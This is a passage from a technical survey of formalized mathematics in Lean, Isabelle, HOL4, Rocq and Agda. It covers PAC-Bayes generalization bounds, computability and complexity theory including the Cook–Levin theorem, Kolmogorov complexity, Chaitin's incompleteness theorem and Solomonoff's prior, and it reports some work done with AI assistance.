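1. Fix a predictor *h*, and let *g* be its true error minus its training error, or 0 if that is negative. By Hoeffding's inequality, P(*g* ≥ *t*) ≤ exp(−2*nt*²) for every *t* > 0. Since exp(2*ng*²) is 1 plus the integral of 4*nt* · exp(2*nt*²) for *t* from 0 to *g*, its expectation is at most 1 plus the integral of 4*nt* from 0 to 1, which is 2*n* + 1.
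2. Now draw *h* from P. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the average over both *h* and the sample is still at most 2*n* + 1.
3. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ the sample is such that E_P[exp(2*ng*²)] ≤ (2*n* + 1)/δ.
4. On such a sample, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality with φ = 2*ng*² gives 2*n* · E_Q[*g*²] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln((2*n* + 1)/δ) for every Q.
5. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the average gap under Q is at most √((KL(Q‖P) + ln((2*n* + 1)/δ))/(2*n*)).

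The event in step 3 does not involve Q, so the learner may choose Q afterwards. Maurer later sharpened the estimate in step 1, and *Bound to Disagree* (2026) gives the resulting bound, with 2√*n* in place of 2*n* + 1. *Mixtures of Transparent Local Models* (2026) states the argument for a general function of the predictor and the sample, and many other PAC-Bayes bounds follow from this version.

For example, take 1,000 hypotheses, a uniform prior, a posterior concentrated on one hypothesis, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Then KL(Q‖P) = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 and ln(2√*n*/δ) = ln 4,000 ≈ 8.29, so the gap is at most √(15.20/20,000) ≈ 0.028. The version proved above gives 0.031.

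Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each hypothesis and adding up the failure probabilities gives a better bound, 0.022. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful when the posterior is spread out. If the posterior is uniform on half of the hypotheses, the divergence is only ln 2 and the PAC-Bayes bound falls to 0.021. With a million hypotheses it is still 0.021, whereas the Hoeffding bound rises to 0.029.

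### PAC-Bayes bounds in Lean

| Project and date | Hypotheses | Complexity term | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLT_Proofs, April 2026 | Finite class | Cross-entropy | A prior that is positive everywhere |
| FormalSLT, Catoni-style, June 2026 | Finite class | KL | A parameter λ, fixed in advance |
| FormalSLT, McAllester-style, June 2026 | Finite class | KL | A limit on the complexity term, or a finite grid of parameters |
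| FormalSLT, Bernstein-style, June 2026 | Finite class | KL | Variance bounds and a bound on an exponential moment |
| FormalSLT, sequential, November 2026 | Any measurable space | KL | A countable list of parameters |

The theorem `pac_bayes_finite` in FLT_Proofs' *PAC-Bayes Bounds*, part of the Formal Learning Theory Kernel, carries McAllester's name but has a different proof. The proof gives each hypothesis *h* a share δP(*h*) of the failure probability δ, where P is the prior, then applies Hoeffding's inequality and averages over the posterior Q. The resulting bound is √((KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) + ln(1/δ))/(2*n*)). The sum KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) is the cross-entropy. With a uniform prior on N hypotheses it equals ln N for every posterior, so spreading out the posterior does not reduce it. The theorem is tighter than Maurer's version when H(Q) is below ln(2√*n*), which for 10,000 examples covers posteriors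 spread evenly over fewer than 200 hypotheses. The file lists the version with KL alone as still to do.

Robert Sneiderman's FormalSLT uses a change of measure. AI agents wrote much of the library, and *From Agents to Axioms* reports that automatic checks accepted 60 of their 67 proposals during a run of about 62 hours in May 2026. The checks tested whether the code compiled and looked for missing proofs and added axioms. They could not show whether a user can expect to satisfy a theorem's hypotheses.

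By June, FormalSLT had the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and several PAC-Bayes bounds for finite classes. One resembles Catoni's bound, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states for general classes. Its proof uses φ = λ · (true error − training error) and Hoeffding's lemma, and for losses in [0, 1] it gives a gap of at most

λ/(8*n*) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, λ = 890 gives about 0.022. The best λ depends on the divergence, which the user learns only after choosing Q, but λ must be fixed before the data arrive. FormalSLT handles this either by fixing a limit on the complexity term in advance or by covering a finite grid of values.

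The Bernstein-style bound assumes more. The user supplies a number for each hypothesis to stand in for the variance of its loss, and a proof that an exponential moment, averaged over the prior, is suitably bounded. This proof is the counterpart of steps 1 and 2 above, so much of the work remains for any concrete problem.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

A guarantee for one fixed sample size can fail if someone checks the results after each new example and stops when they look good. A crude fix is to divide the allowed failure probability δ among all sample sizes, giving size *n* a share of δ/(*n*(*n* + 1)). In the earlier example, this raises the bound from 0.028 to 0.041.

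A better remedy uses an e-process, a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Using this inequality in place of Markov's in step 3 gives a bound that holds for all sample sizes simultaneously.

By November 2026, FormalSLT had such anytime bounds. For independent, identically distributed data, one theorem covers every sample size of at least 2 and every admissible posterior, and uses the sample variance rather than a supplied variance. A sequential construction extends to arbitrary measurable hypothesis spaces and continuous posteriors, which the June version had listed as missing. It still requires a fixed list of positively weighted parameters λ.

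Other theorems allow each observation to depend on earlier ones, but they bound the risk along the observed path, not the risk after deployment. To bound long-run risk, the user must supply either a transition kernel known to be contracting (it brings any two starting distributions closer together) or a finite list of candidates.

Continuous hypothesis spaces need extra conditions. Swapping the averages in step 2 requires the loss to be jointly measurable in the predictor and the example. *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (2026) states this condition explicitly. The posterior must also be absolutely continuous with respect to the prior. If the prior on a neural network's weights is Gaussian, a posterior concentrated on a single weight vector *w* has infinite divergence. Adding Gaussian noise of variance σ²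 to each weight makes the divergence finite. It equals ‖*w*‖²/(2σ²) if the prior is centred at 0 with the same variance.

An AI system called *ProofLoom* (2026) completed a KL calculation in Lean for sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. The existing theorem about Gaussian divergences used a different coordinate type, so the system first had to prove that the distributions matched. The generalization theorem also needs a bound on the size of the noise and further comparisons between events.

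None of the Lean projects' pages lists the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality, which Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, treats as a standard result. It bounds the KL divergence between two coins, whose probabilities of heads are the posterior's average training error and its average true error, by (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√*n*/δ))/*n*. Applying Pinsker's inequality gives Maurer's version of McAllester's bound, which is much looser when the training error is small. If the chosen hypothesis in the example makes no training errors, the kl inequality bounds its true error by 0.0015, compared with 0.028 from Maurer's version. FormalSLT's variance-based bounds should recover part of this improvement. A direct proof of the kl inequality could use the two-coin divergence already in zetesis-puremath, but it would also need Maurer's moment estimate.

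## Computability and computational complexity

The learners in the theorems above are arbitrary functions, so none of those theorems shows that a program could do the learning. Stating that a program could do it requires a definition of computable functions, and stating that it could do it quickly requires a definition of running time. Mathlib has had computable functions, the halting problem and Rice's theorem since about 2018. In September 2026 it still had no complexity classes such as P or NP, but two separate Lean projects had defined many.

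### Recursive functions, halting and reductions

A function on the natural numbers is primitive recursive if one can build it from the constant 0, the successor function and projections (which pick out one of several inputs) using composition and primitive recursion. Primitive recursion defines *h* from *f* and *g* by

*h*(*z*, 0) = *f*(*z*) and *h*(*z*, *n* + 1) = *g*(*z*, *n*, *h*(*z*, *n*)).

Addition and multiplication are primitive recursive. Partial recursive functions may also use unbounded search, which returns the smallest *n* that passes a test and runs forever if there is none. A computable function is a partial recursive function that always returns a value. The Ackermann function is computable but grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

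A set is recursively enumerable (r.e.) if some program halts on exactly its members, and computable if some program correctly answers yes or no for every input. By Post's theorem, a set is computable if and only if both it and its complement are r.e., since one can run the two programs in parallel and wait for one to halt. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program halts on a fixed input. It is r.e., because one can run the program, but it is not computable.

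A many-one reduction from A to B is a computable function *f* such that *x* is in A exactly when *f*(*x*) is in B. If B is computable, then so is A. A reduction from the halting problem to B therefore proves that B is not computable.

### Mathlib's codes and universal function

The Mathlib theory comes from *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* (Carneiro, 2018). Carneiro chose recursive functions because Turing machines need long encoding arguments before any interesting results can be proved. The basic functions take one number, and a pairing function encodes several inputs as that number. The pair (*a*, *b*) becomes *b*² + *a* if *a* < *b*, and *a*² + *a* + *b* otherwise, so (2, 3) becomes 11.

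Types other than the natural numbers need an encoding as numbers. If someone gave even numbers to the programs that halt and odd numbers to the rest, the halting problem would become trivial. Lean's type-class mechanism avoids conflicting encodings by assigning each type one standard encoding, built up from those of its parts. Mathlib's `Primcodable` class also requires the function that decodes a number and re-encodes the result to be primitive recursive. That condition alone does not rule out the even–odd encoding, because re-encoding returns the same number. A reader should therefore check any new encoding that a project declares.

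In Mathlib, programs are elements of a type `Code` with eight constructors, one for each way of building a partial recursive function. Each program also has a number. For example, the program that adds 2 by composing the successor function with itself has the number 17. The function `eval` takes a code and an input and returns the result, if there is one. Since Lean functions always return a value, Mathlib represents a partial result as a proposition that the result exists, together with a function that turns any proof of that proposition into the value.

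Carneiro showed that `eval` is itself partial recursive by first defining a version with a budget *k*. This version returns "none" if *k* is too small, so it always terminates, and it is primitive recursive because its results can be tabulated from those for smaller budgets and shorter codes. Searching for the first *k* that gives a value yields `eval`, a universal function that can run every program.

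A fixed-point theorem follows. For every partial recursive F(*c*, *n*), some code *c* computes F(*c*, ·), so a program can in effect use its own code. Rice's theorem then has a short proof. Let C be a set of partial functions, and suppose a program could decide from any code whether the function that code computes is in C. Take partial recursive functions *f* in C and *g* outside C. Let F(*c*, *n*) be *g*(*n*) if *c* computes a function in C, and *f*(*n*) otherwise. By the fixed-point theorem, some *c* computes F(*c*, ·). If that function is in C, then it is *g*, which is outside C. If it is outside C, then it is *f*, which is in C. Both cases are contradictory, so no such program exists. Taking C to be the set of partial functions defined at 0 shows that the halting problem is not computable.

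The paper's prose version of the theorem omits the condition that *f* and *g* are partial recursive, and without it the theorem is false when C is the set of all partial recursive functions. The Lean theorem in Mathlib's *Computability theory and the halting problem* includes the condition.

Mathlib also constructs a Turing machine that simulates any given partial recursive function. The first version used an infinite set of states, so it was not clearly a Turing machine. A later change, *feat(computability/tm_to_partrec): prove finiteness*, proved that finitely many states are enough. A full equivalence also requires a proof that every function a Turing machine can compute is partial recursive, which that change does not address.

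### What a proof of computability costs

A function defined in Lean needs a separate proof that it is computable in Mathlib's sense. For doubling, the proof is one line that combines the lemma for addition with the identity function. Longer definitions need a proof that follows their structure step by step, and a definition must be rewritten if it uses a kind of recursion that has no matching lemma.

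Proving that folding a function over a list is primitive recursive is a typical case. The Lean definition recurses on the list, but primitive recursion allows recursion only on a natural number. Carneiro kept the result so far and the rest of the list as a pair, then repeated one processing step as many times as the list's code number. This is always enough because the code is at least as large as the list's length. But stating the theorem required a suitable encoding of lists, and proving the encoding suitable required folds. Carneiro avoided this circularity by starting with lists of natural numbers.

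Conditionals were harder. Consider a program that should return *f*(*a*) if *n* = 0 and *g*(*a*) otherwise. If it is built with primitive recursion, it always evaluates *f*(*a*) first, so it runs forever when *f*(*a*) is undefined, even if the answer should be *g*(*a*). The solution is to choose between the codes of *f* and *g*, which are numbers, and then run the chosen code using the universal function, which must already be available.

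The four files had 3,340 lines, of which 1,338 were about primitive recursive functions, mostly lemmas for users to combine. The library has grown since. In June 2026, Mathlib's *Computable and Recursively Enumerable Predicates* had a lemma stating that if a test is computable and every input has some *n* that passes it, then the function returning the smallest such *n* is computable.

### Machines, codes or no model at all

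Formalizations in other proof assistants use different models of computation. In Isabelle, Xu, Zhang and Urban built a universal Turing machine and proved the halting problem undecidable. In HOL4, Norrish used the λ-calculus to formalize Rice's theorem and recursively enumerable sets. In both cases, proving a function computable requires writing a program for it in the model and verifying that program.

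Synthetic computability needs no model of computation, because every function definable in Rocq without axioms is itself a program and therefore computable. A reduction from P to Q is any such function *f* for which P(*x*) holds exactly when Q(*f*(*x*)) does, and nobody has to rewrite *f* as a machine program. Rocq's library of undecidable problems uses this definition, and contributors add a new problem by reducing a known one to it. One chain of reductions goes from Turing machines through Minsky machines, which only count up and down, to Diophantine equations, proving that Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable.

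In this library, a problem is "undecidable" if a decision procedure for it would give one for the halting problem. One cannot prove in Rocq alone that no function decides halting, because classical axioms that provide such a function can be added consistently. Adding an axiom for a universal program instead makes it possible to prove Rice's theorem and much else, but that axiom contradicts `Classical.choice`.

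The synthetic definition would therefore be useless in Mathlib. If Q holds for some instance *y* and fails for some instance *z*, Lean accepts, with `Classical.choice`, the function that maps *x* to *y* if P(*x*) holds and to *z* otherwise. Every problem P would then reduce to Q.

| Approach | To show that a function is computable | Meaning of undecidability | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machines or λ-calculus | Write a program in the model and verify it | No program in the model decides the problem | One can count steps |
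| Codes for recursive functions | Combine lemmas that follow the definition | No code decides the problem | Needs a separate cost measure |
| Synthetic | Define it without axioms | Deciding the problem would decide halting | Functions have no step count |

Some theories need explicit programs. For example, the Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Proving that arithmetic is undecidable also uses recursively enumerable (r.e.) sets. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) prove in Lean that suitable formal theories can represent every r.e. set.

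### Learners that must be programs

In inductive inference, the learner must be a program. Balbach (2020) formalized parts of this theory for Isabelle's AFP in *Some classical results in inductive inference of recursive functions*. The learner, called a strategy, is a partial recursive function. It receives the values *f*(0), *f*(1), *f*(2), … of an unknown computable function and outputs a program number after each one. It learns *f* in the limit if its outputs eventually stay fixed at the number of a program for *f*. A class of functions belongs to LIM if a single strategy learns every function in the class in the limit.

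A computable learner can learn every primitive recursive function by going through a list of their definitions and outputting the first one that agrees with the data so far. Every wrong candidate eventually disagrees, so the learner settles on a correct one. This method fails for the class of all computable functions, because no program can list programs for all of them without including some that run forever on some inputs. A learner that need not be computable could use a list without those programs and would learn every computable function. The Formal Learning Theory Kernel defines a learner as any function, which would therefore make this part of the subject trivial.

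*Theory Inductive_Inference_Basics*, a file of the entry, covers the question of whether the union of two learnable classes is learnable. A standard counterexample shows that for LIM it need not be. Let U contain every computable function *f* whose first value *f*(0) is a program number for *f*, and let V contain every function that is 0 from some point on. A strategy can learn U by always outputting *f*(0), and V by assuming that all unseen values are 0.

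Suppose one strategy learned both U and V. By the fixed-point theorem, we can construct a computable function *f* that starts with its own program number and is extended in stages. At each stage, the values so far can be continued with 0, 0, 0, … or with 1, 0, 0, …. These continuations give two different functions in V, so the strategy must end up with different programs for them. It therefore changes its current guess on at least one continuation. The construction searches for a point where that happens, adds the values up to that point to *f*, and repeats. The resulting *f* belongs to U, but the strategy changes its guess on *f* infinitely often. Therefore, no strategy learns all computable functions.

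Balbach also covers stricter kinds of learning, such as finite learning, in which the strategy may output only one hypothesis. V is not finitely learnable, because the next value could still be 1 after any number of zeros.

### Counting steps

A Lean function has no running time. Lean can prove that insertion sort and merge sort are equal as functions on lists of numbers, so no property of functions can distinguish the fast one from the slow one. Mathlib's encoding of lists as natural numbers doesn't solve this problem, because even a list of seven zeros has a code of about 210 billion.

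In CSLib's first solution, the `TimeM` type that Barrett and colleagues describe, a program returns its result together with a cost, and the programmer marks each operation that should add to the cost. Their example is a proof that merge sort makes at most *n* · ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ comparisons on a list of length *n*. If the programmer forgets a mark, the theorem is still valid, but it is about the wrong count. The method also cannot prove that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain number of steps, because it analyses one program at a time.

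Defining complexity classes requires a concrete model of computation. P contains the problems that some machine decides in a number of steps polynomial in the input's length. NP contains those for which a machine can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time.

Mathlib's *Computable functions* defines polynomial-time computability using a machine with finitely many stacks, but proves this property only for the identity function. By August 2026 CSLib had Turing machines and a similar definition. Senellart and Gnatenko (2026) report in *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* that neither library had a complexity class, a resource-bounded reduction, or a proof that a problem is complete for a class. Bailey (2025) had written short definitions to state P versus NP in DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures,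 and in *Complexity Theory in CSLib* suggested developing the subject in CSLib, partly because proving known relationships between classes would test whether the definitions were right.

### The Cook–Levin theorem

The Cook–Levin theorem states that SAT, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula has a satisfying assignment, is NP-complete. To prove it, one writes a formula that describes a polynomial-length run of a machine that checks proposed solutions to an NP problem. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine accepts some proposed solution.

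Balbach's *The Cook-Levin theorem* (2023) formalizes that result in Isabelle with multi-tape Turing machines. The proof first converts every polynomial-time machine into an oblivious two-tape machine, whose head positions at each step depend only on the length of the input. The formula can therefore refer to these positions regardless of how the run goes. Balbach also constructs the polynomial-time machine needed to write the formula.

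Gäher and Kunze had proved the theorem in Rocq in 2021 using the call-by-value λ-calculus, which made the reductions easier to program. They still found resource analysis "a major overhead". Forster, Kunze and Wuttke had earlier written about 19,000 lines of Rocq on verified Turing machines and concluded that Turing machines were "inherently infeasible" for such work.

On paper, one proves further problems NP-complete by reducing SAT to them, but in these formalizations each new reduction also needs a proof that it runs in polynomial time. Senellart and Gnatenko found four earlier developments, which together had seven completeness theorems by September 2026. One Isabelle project had reductions for all of Karp's 21 problems, but its proof that SAT is NP-hard, on which the other results depend, had an unproved lemma. Senellart and Gnatenko excluded further projects whose main theorems were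 unproved or vacuous.

### Complexity classes from logic

Senellart and Gnatenko avoided most step counting by defining complexity classes through logic. A problem is a property of finite structures, such as graphs, that does not depend on the names of their elements. By Fagin's theorem, a property is in NP exactly when an existential second-order sentence defines it. Such a sentence asserts that there are sets or relations satisfying a first-order condition. For example, a graph is 3-colourable if there are three sets of vertices such that every vertex is in at least one set and no set contains both ends of an edge.

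Reductions are first-order formulas that describe the new structure in terms of the old. For example, the reduction from clique to independent set joins *x* and *y* in the new graph when *x* ≠ *y* and the old graph has no edge between them. Every reduction of this kind runs in polynomial time, so nobody has to prove this for each one.

The library has 212,000 lines and 73 completeness theorems for 14 complexity classes, covering all of Karp's problems. A typical new problem took 869 lines. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to help write the Lean code, including most of the proofs, and wrote or reviewed the main definitions and theorems themselves. The library has no `sorry` and adds no axioms.

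The library defines NP as the class of problems expressible in existential second-order logic, so it also needs a link to machines. Senellart and Gnatenko encode a nondeterministic machine and its input as a finite structure, and ask whether the machine accepts within as many steps as the structure has elements. They prove that NP consists of exactly the problems that reduce to this one. They also count the lines in each project that its machine-based version of Cook–Levin depends on, excluding outside libraries.

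| Project | System | Model | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balbach | Isabelle | Multi-tape Turing machines | 43,946 |
| *Complexitylib* | Lean | Multi-tape Turing machines | 29,693 |
| Gäher and Kunze | Rocq | λ-calculus | 19,658 |
| Senellart and Gnatenko | Lean | Logic, with machines as data | 6,262 |

The two Lean figures are the most comparable, though the projects represent inputs differently.

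The logical approach has no clock, so it cannot express running times such as O(*n*²) or prove the time hierarchy theorem, which states that machines with enough extra time can solve more problems. When a user starts from ordinary data such as lists, the library requires the encoded structure to have roughly the right size but does not measure how long the encoding takes. Most of the classes are known to agree with the usual definitions on strings, but the project has not formalized this. The library does prove that its class of r.e. problems matches Mathlib's definition.

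### Turing machines in Lean

*Complexitylib* is a separate Lean project that measures running time, which the logical approach does not. By October 2026 it included proofs of the time hierarchy theorem and Savitch's theorem, which implies that nondeterministic machines can solve no more problems in polynomial space than deterministic ones. It also included the PCP theorem, under which every problem in NP has proofs that a randomized checker can test by reading only a constant number of bits. AI assistants helped write the project, and an automatic check confirms that no theorem depends on `sorry` or an added axiom.

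Senellart and Gnatenko prove in Lean that NL, the class of problems solvable nondeterministically in logarithmic space, is closed under complement, which Complexitylib had proved only conditionally. Complexitylib also proves that its machines and CSLib's simulate each other with constant-factor overhead, so its class P matches CSLib's polynomial time. Results about P can therefore carry over to CSLib, even though P is defined outside it. *TCSlib*, a separate Lean library, covers Turing machines, circuits and decision trees, with conversions between them.

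Formalizing efficient PAC learning, in which the learner must run in polynomial time, would require both a learning theory project and a machine model. Complexitylib's probabilistic machines are a possible starting point, but a user would have to encode samples and hypotheses as strings and connect the machine's output to a definition of PAC learning. The projects also used different versions of Lean. Complexitylib used a pre-release of Lean 4.35.0 in October, six minor versions after the one the Formal Learning Theory Kernel used in April.

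## Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Solomonoff induction gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, and AIXI is an idealized agent that uses such predictions to choose its actions. HOL4 and Rocq users formalized the basic theorems about Kolmogorov complexity in 2021 and 2022. A separate Lean project formalized much more in 2026, including Solomonoff induction by November. A web search in December 2026 found no Lean formalization of AIXI.

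### Plain and prefix complexity

Here a machine is a partial computable function M from binary strings to binary strings, and a program for *x* is a string *p* with M(*p*) = *x*. The plain complexity C(*x*) is the length of the shortest program for *x* on a fixed universal machine, one that can simulate every other machine with only a constant increase in program length.

The prefix complexity K(*x*) has the same definition, but uses only prefix-free machines, on which no valid program is the beginning of another. For example, 0, 10 and 11 can all be valid programs on one such machine, but 1 and 10 cannot. Programs for these machines are called self-delimiting because the machine can detect where each one ends.

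Self-delimiting programs are slightly longer than plain ones. A string of *n* bits has plain complexity at most *n* plus a constant, because the program can contain the string itself. A self-delimiting program also has to mark where the string ends, for example by giving its length first. For a string of 1,000 bits, the program can start with ten ones, a zero and the ten binary digits of 1,000, which adds 21 bits.

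In return, the programs of a prefix-free machine satisfy Kraft's inequality, which says that the sum of 2^(−|*p*|) over all of them is at most 1. Each term is the probability that a series of fair coin tosses begins with *p*, and no series can begin with two different programs. For plain complexity, the sum of 2^(−C(*x*)) over all strings is infinite, because each of the 2ⁿ strings of length *n* contributes at least 2^(−*n* − *c*), so every length adds at least 2^(−*c*).

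### Invariance and uncomputability

The invariance theorem states that changing the universal machine changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant. Roos's lecture notes, *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, give a short proof. Let U be universal and V any other machine. Some string *q* makes U simulate V, so that U(*qp*) = V(*p*) for every *p*. If *p* is the shortest program for *x* on V, then *qp* is a program for *x* on U, so the complexity of *x* on U is at most |*q*| more than on V. If V is also universal, the same argument with U and V swapped gives the bound in the other direction.

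To formalize this, a library needs a universal machine whose programs are strings, and a way to combine *q* and *p* that adds only a constant number of bits. Mathlib's universal function takes a code and an input, but Mathlib's standard pairing function roughly squares the larger number, doubling its length. Pairing the code 17 with a 1,000-bit input gives about 2,000 bits. Writing the code in self-delimiting form, as 11111010001, and putting it before the input gives 1,011 bits. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh (2025) give the same warning about pairing functions.

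The proof that complexity is uncomputable uses Berry's paradox, about "the smallest number not definable in under twelve words". Suppose a program could compute C. Another program could then take a number *n*, go through all strings in order and print the first one with complexity above *n*. Such a string exists because fewer than 2^(*n* + 1) programs have at most *n* bits. But the search program and *n* together describe the printed string, and their total length is a constant *c* plus the number of binary digits of *n*. If *c* is 100, then *n* = 107 gives a contradiction, because 107 has seven binary digits and the string would have complexity both above 107 and at most 107.

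This proof needs unbounded search, a count of short programs, and a bound on the length of *n* in binary. Mathlib's computability theory provides the search but does not measure input length, so a project has to add its own encoding of strings and prove length bounds for it.

### Isabelle, HOL4 and Rocq

The Kraft–Chaitin theorem is a converse to Kraft's inequality. Suppose a program lists pairs (*n*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), each consisting of a length and a string, and the sum of 2^(−*n*ᵢ) is at most 1. Then some prefix-free machine has, for every pair, a program of length *n*ᵢ that prints *y*ᵢ. The theorem can be used to assign a program of about *n* bits to a string with probability 2^(−*n*).

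*Every Computably Enumerable Random Real Is Provably Computably Enumerable Random* (Calude and Hay, 2008) formalizes the algorithm behind the theorem in Isabelle. The algorithm keeps a list of unused prefixes. For each request, it takes the longest one that doesn't exceed the requested length and pads it with zeros to that length. For requests of length 2, 3 and 4, in that order, it assigns 00, 010 and 0110. The unused prefixes always have different lengths, so if they were all longer than the requested length *n*, their total probability would be below 2^(−*n*). A request that fits within the remaining probability therefore always succeeds.

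The Isabelle theorems state that the assigned strings have the requested lengths, that none is a prefix of another, and that later requests do not change earlier assignments. The proof took 102 theorems and lemmas and exposed a mistake in the original algorithm. However, these theorems cover only finite lists of lengths. They do not mention the strings *y*ᵢ or construct a machine, so they cover only the combinatorial part of the theorem.

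*On the formalisation of Kolmogorov complexity* (Carpenter Catt and Norrish, 2021) defines the complexity of binary strings in HOL4. It proves invariance, uncomputability, several inequalities between complexities, and the Kraft and Kolmogorov–Kraft inequalities, which belong to the prefix theory. The work builds on Norrish's *Mechanised Computability Theory*, which already had a universal machine. Its stated motivation includes universal artificial intelligence, the theory to which AIXI belongs, but its listed results do not include Solomonoff induction.

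In *Synthetic Kolmogorov Complexity in Coq*, Forster, Kunze and Lauermann (2022) used the synthetic approach in Rocq, with an abstract universal function. They gave one general definition of complexity and applied it to several definitions from the literature. They proved that complexity is uncomputable and that the nonrandom numbers, which have descriptions shorter than themselves, form a simple set. This means a program can list the nonrandom numbers, but no program can list an infinite set of random ones. If one could, a short program could search the list and output a random number whose shortest description is much longer than that program, a contradiction similar to Berry's paradox.

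The Rocq work grew out of Lauermann's (2021) bachelor's thesis, *A Formalization of Kolmogorov Complexity in Synthetic Computability Theory*. Lauermann also proved the invariance theorem and a lower bound on the number of random numbers of each length, and planned but did not complete a proof of a harder theorem of Kummer's, that the nonrandom numbers are complete under truth-table reductions.

### The Lean library

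Milovanov (2026) announced a Lean development in *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity* on February 23. It covered plain complexity, a universal machine built on Mathlib's partial recursive functions, the invariance theorem, the existence of incompressible strings, and uncomputability.

By June, when its front page was titled *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, the library also had prefix machines, prefix complexity, Kraft's inequality and its converse, and Kraft–Chaitin-style constructions. The page described the prefix theory as still under development and did not claim the exact coding theorem, by which K(*x*) equals the negative logarithm of a universal probability up to a constant.

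*Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, the library's front page as of mid-November, lists monotone complexity, algorithmic randomness, Solomonoff induction and several results from recent research papers. The library follows Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin's textbook *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness* and includes a table showing which items in the book it covers. An automatic check looks for `sorry` and added axioms. The entry *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026) in Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a November 15 release for Lean 4.35.0 and an earlier one for Lean 4.28, so users of somewhat older projects may not have to port the code.

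Formalization also uncovered errors in the literature. The library has counterexamples to some printed claims in Dinowitz's *Point-to-set principles in dynamical systems* (2026) and to a lemma in a 2024 paper by Milovanov. It also changes one construction from a 2014 paper whose proof appears to have a gap, though no author has confirmed the gap.

Duve and Roth, in *Foundations of Algorithmic Randomness and Computability*, describe a separate Lean formalization of material on those two subjects.

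### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

The reasoning behind Berry's paradox also leads to Chaitin's theorem, which limits what a formal theory can prove. If T is a consistent theory that can verify finished computations, and a program can list T's theorems, then there is a number L such that T cannot prove "K(*x*) > L" for any string *x*. Yet all but finitely many strings have complexity above L.

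*The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) gives a short proof, roughly as follows. A program searches the theorems of T for one of the form "K(*x*) > L", then prints *x*. The program's length is a constant plus about log₂ L bits, or slightly more if it is self-delimiting, so it is below L for large L. If the search succeeded, *x* would therefore have complexity at most L. The program's run can be checked in T, so T would prove both "K(*x*) > L" and its negation.

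Milovanov's library proves results of this kind for an abstract formal system, defined by a list of properties that a theory must have. To apply the results to a particular theory, for example Peano arithmetic, a user must prove that the theory has those properties. Saitou and Noguchi have formalized concrete arithmetical theories in Lean, and their work should supply much of what that proof needs.

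*Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (Coquand, 2026) presents a concrete version of Chaitin's incompleteness theorem in Agda, for a weak theory called Basic Recursive Arithmetic. Anthropic's Claude wrote all the Agda code, which has no gaps or added assumptions. Programs are natural numbers, and the short ones are those below 3^(L + 1), so no separate list of them is necessary. The formal theorem gives a function that turns any proof of "K(*x*) > L" into a proof of 0 = 1.

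The difficult part was running programs inside the theory. Basic Recursive Arithmetic has no quantifiers, so it cannot express that a program halts after some number of steps. Instead, the proof has to give a term of the theory large enough to serve as the number of steps. Claude designed the interpreter without help but could not find such a term. Coquand suggested a method due to Gandy and Howard, which pairs each function with a second function that bounds the steps needed to evaluate the first. Claude then completed the proof.

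### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence without assuming a particular model of how the sequence arises. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend it as an answer to the problem of induction.

It uses semimeasures, which resemble probability distributions but may lose some probability along the way. A semimeasure ν assigns each finite binary string a number from 0 to 1 such that

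ν(*x*) ≥ ν(*x*0) + ν(*x*1).

One can think of ν(*x*) as the probability that the sequence begins with *x*. The difference between the two sides is the probability that it stops after *x*. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if a program can list, for each *x*, rational lower bounds that rise towards ν(*x*). The program need not output how close the latest bound is.

Solomonoff's prior M(*x*) is the probability that a universal monotone machine's output begins with *x* when its input is a sequence of fair coin tosses. A monotone machine reads its input bit by bit and never erases output. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) uses a definition of this kind. M is only a semimeasure because the machine may read forever without printing another bit. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* shows that one can develop the theory without first defining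 Kolmogorov complexity.

Another definition makes the prior M a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with positive weights that add up to at most 1. M then dominates each semimeasure ν in the sum, since M(*x*) ≥ *w*ν(*x*) for every *x*, where *w* is the weight of ν and the other terms are nonnegative. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the weight of a distribution μ is 2^(−K(μ)) up to a constant factor.

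The error bound follows from dominance. Suppose the sequence comes from a computable distribution μ with weight *w*. At each step, μ and M each give a probability that the next bit is 1. The expected sum of the squared differences between these probabilities, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most ½ ln(1/*w*).

1. By dominance, ln(μ(*x*)/M(*x*)) ≤ ln(1/*w*) for every *x*.
2. By the chain rule, the expected KL divergences between the predictions for the first *n* bits add up to at most the average of this logarithm over strings of length *n*.
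3. By Pinsker's inequality, each squared difference is at most half of the corresponding divergence. M may give some probability to stopping, which counts as a third outcome.

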